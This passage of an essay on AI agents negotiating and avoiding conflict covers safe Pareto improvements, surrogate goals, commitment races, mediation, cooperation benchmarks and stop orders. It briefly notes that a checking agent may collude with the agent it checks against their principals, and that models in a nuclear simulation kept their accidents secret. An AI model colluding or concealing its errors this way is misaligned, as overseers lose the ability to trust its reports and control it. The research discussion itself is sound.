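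The experiment also gave every agent its opponent's true code. In a real dispute, a party could show one program and run another, or replace its program the next day. A partial view may still help. In Duclaux and colleagues' own prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. But Duclaux and colleagues also warn that an agent meant to check another's work may use the same transparency to collude with it against the people they work for.

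### Making a failed bargain less harmful

Programs that can enforce a ceasefire can enforce almost any division of the prize equally well, so the two sides still have to agree on one. They may fail to agree if each expects to do well without a deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that help regardless of whose expectation is right. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played.

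In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both send an army with the demand, they fight a devastating war. The countries therefore tell their commissions to leave the army at home, but to treat a clash of two unarmed demands as if it were that war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash now does no damage.

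This assumes that the commissions never pick an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are reasonable for careful players. A language model may not meet the second, since models in the nuclear benchmark often changed their answers to an identical question.

The countries also have to trust that the commissions will follow such odd instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids the need for this trust by using only promises that anyone can check afterwards. Its example is a dispute over a seaway opened by melting ice. Each country can send its navy or just announce a claim. If each expects to send its navy unopposed and get 5, no fixed deal can satisfy both, because the best outcome is worth only 7 in total. Instead, the countries secretly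 write down what they would have done, reveal their choices together, and carry out a milder outcome they agreed on beforehand.

| What the countries write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One "navy", one "announce" | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so a country that would have sent its navy has the same reason to write "navy". (The published table has −5.5 in the last row, which doesn't fit this formula.) War is still possible under the agreement. To reach a payoff of −4, the countries toss a coin between joint control and a real naval battle, because a painless clash would change how they play.

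A clash can also hurt the players without destroying anything. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), two players would lose 9 each in a clash, while every other outcome is worth 6 to them in total. They agree that if both choose the aggressive option, they will take one of the good outcomes and pay 24 to an outsider, so each still loses 9. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each player independently has a one-in-six chance of being aggressive, the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point, which the players keep. Because the outsider profits from a clash, it must have no way to cause one.

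An agent can also apply the idea to threats against it. Suppose a rival threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking a firm. The firm could give its agent a surrogate goal, which makes the agent care as much about the rival burning 100 dollars as it does about the attack. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the firm is unharmed.

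Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried this in 101 scenarios with older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Telling a model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Their best method, taking side effects into account, used three prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and one to get a response without mentioning the substitution. Further training matched ordinary responses about as well, but it also changed the model's behaviour in unrelated situations where money might burn. The agents could only give in or refuse, and no real opponent had to decide whether the harmless threat was worth making.

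For tireless agents, a surrogate goal has an advantage over simply making conflict less damaging. Less damage prolongs an endurance contest, but an agent with a surrogate goal treats a harmless loss as a real one, so it has the same reason to stop while its principal loses less.

### Early commitments and rival bargains

The ability to make binding promises can also cause conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Because verifying what the other has done takes time, both may commit before checking, in the hope that the other will adjust. Their demands then total 120 per cent, and they are as stuck as two of Abreu and Gul's stubborn players, although both were flexible until they committed.

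An agent could commit to demanding 60 per cent unless the other side has already made an incompatible demand. But announcing this gives its rival a reason to make a high demand first. Collecting all commitments at the same time would remove the advantage of moving first, though the demands could still clash.

A renegotiation program keeps its original demand, but if bargaining fails and the other side has a similar program, it proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts it if the two proposals match. For example, the two sides might accept the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give a general form of these programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*.

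The two sides may disagree about which less harmful outcome to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe improvement on tens of thousands of random games. Letting players pay each other made improvements available much more often but also tended to make choosing between them harder, because every payment benefits one side at the other's expense.

DiGiovanni and his co-authors offer a partial answer. Each side accepts a set of fallback outcomes, but none that gives its opponent more than the opponent would have got by giving in. If both demand 60 per cent, each can fall back to 40, and the remaining 20 goes to waste. Each side then gets what it would have got by conceding, so neither has gained or lost by holding out.

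This proof assumes that each program can check how the other would have acted in different circumstances. It also relies on assumptions about how opponents treat those who offer a fallback. A principal that expects failure to do little harm has a reason to demand more from the start, so the other side needs some assurance that the fallback hasn't raised the demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements anyway, but that they may rule them out by committing too hastily. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

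### What outsiders can add

Human ceasefires face the same problem of trust, and outsiders often help solve it. In a 2003 article, the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna tested whether the terms of a ceasefire between states affect how long it lasts. Strong agreements might be easier to sign where peace was likely anyway, so she controlled for how decisive and how deadly the war had been and for the two sides' relative strength. Peace still lasted longer under stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all helped peace last.

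According to Fortna, such terms work because they make an attack less rewarding, reduce doubt about the other side's intentions and keep accidents from escalating. All three effects would matter for tireless agents. A buffer zone gives warning of an attack even if nobody can read the attacker's code. A joint commission might have helped in Payne's nuclear simulation, where the models kept their accidents secret.

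Mediators have less power because they can only propose terms. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had language models play the parties in mediated disputes. When the two sides wanted the same resources, 55 per cent of mediations succeeded. The success rate rose to 90 per cent if the parties were told to collaborate and fell to 1 per cent if they were told to compete.

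A mediator can hear in private what the parties won't tell each other. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, people negotiated the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed, an AI interviewed each person separately and proposed a better deal, which took effect only if both accepted. On a seven-point scale, these people were 0.74 points more satisfied with their final agreement than people in a comparison group, who had to keep their first deal. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a second chance.

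But people may not tell a mediator the truth. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a sale may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a deal whenever both could gain, unless an outsider subsidises it. Mediators are therefore more useful if they can verify facts as well as listen.

An arbitrator imposes a settlement, so the dispute ends even if neither party is willing to concede. If the parties expect the arbitrator to split the difference, each has a reason to make extreme claims. Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for salary disputes, discourages this by making the arbitrator choose one side's last offer unchanged. Two firms can agree to arbitration in advance and rely on a court to enforce the result, but states at war usually have no such court.

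*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to make language models cooperate. It tested six models on four dilemmas, including one with the payoffs in the table above. Without any of these methods, the models consistently defected. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing. Contracts and mediators worked best, though these mediators act for the parties instead of proposing terms. For example, a mediator might hold fire for both sides if both delegate their decision to it, but attack on behalf of a side that delegates alone. Delegating then earns a side 2 instead of 1 if the other side also delegates, and loses it nothing if the other side attacks.

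A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose a side that attacks while the other holds fire must pay the other 1.5. Attacking a side that holds fire then brings 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from mutual restraint, and holding fire is the better choice whatever the other side does. This assumes that someone can collect the payment, just as mediation assumes that the mediator is trustworthy.

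### Checking the talks and ordering a stop

Agents from different firms already have common standards for exchanging messages. More than 150 organisations use Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025. It specifies how agents find each other and pass on tasks, but not what makes a negotiation sound. The checking program that made outcomes less variable in Albayaydh and Zhao's experiment is part of a proposal to fill this gap.

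Albayaydh and Zhao write the rules of a negotiation into the format of the messages. For instance, every offer must carry the next turn number, and nobody can move the deadline once talks have begun. A checker between the agents returns any message that breaks a rule and keeps a record. In auctions, bidders first send a sealed version of their bid, and the checker later confirms that the opened bid matches it.

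These rules kept the talks orderly but did not ensure good deals. In the bargaining task, the agents had different favourites among two goods, and each valued its favourite twice as highly as the other, so each should have taken all of its favourite. Splitting both goods evenly would have captured 75 per cent of the possible value. With the checker running, one small Llama model averaged 78 per cent and a larger one 83 per cent.

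The auction used a rule under which honest bids are always best. The larger model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while the smaller model did so in only one. The item still went to the right bidder every time with both models, so the results alone would not have revealed the difference. In a harder task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the task's strict format and the small model partly caused the failures.

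The checker can examine only what passes through it. It can reject a late offer, but it can't determine whether an agent is lying about its limit or whether the agent's principal is preparing an attack during the talks.

A principal also needs a way to call off its own agent. The Agent2Agent protocol includes "canceled" as a task state, so there is a standard way to record a stop. But recording a stop doesn't recall a drone, and it doesn't stop the opponent or a second agent that the first has delegated work to. A party to a lawsuit may be content to drop its claim, but in a war a one-sided stop can amount to surrender, so each principal will want a stop that takes effect on both sides or leaves its own defences running.

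Stop orders also weaken some commitments. The program that holds fire only for its own copy keeps the peace because it is certain to attack any other program. If its principal can cancel that attack, an opponent may gamble that the principal will. Stop orders don't weaken a promise not to attack, because they only make the agent do less. Principals who want to keep control of their agents therefore have a reason to rely more on buffer zones, deposits and inspections than on automatic retaliation.
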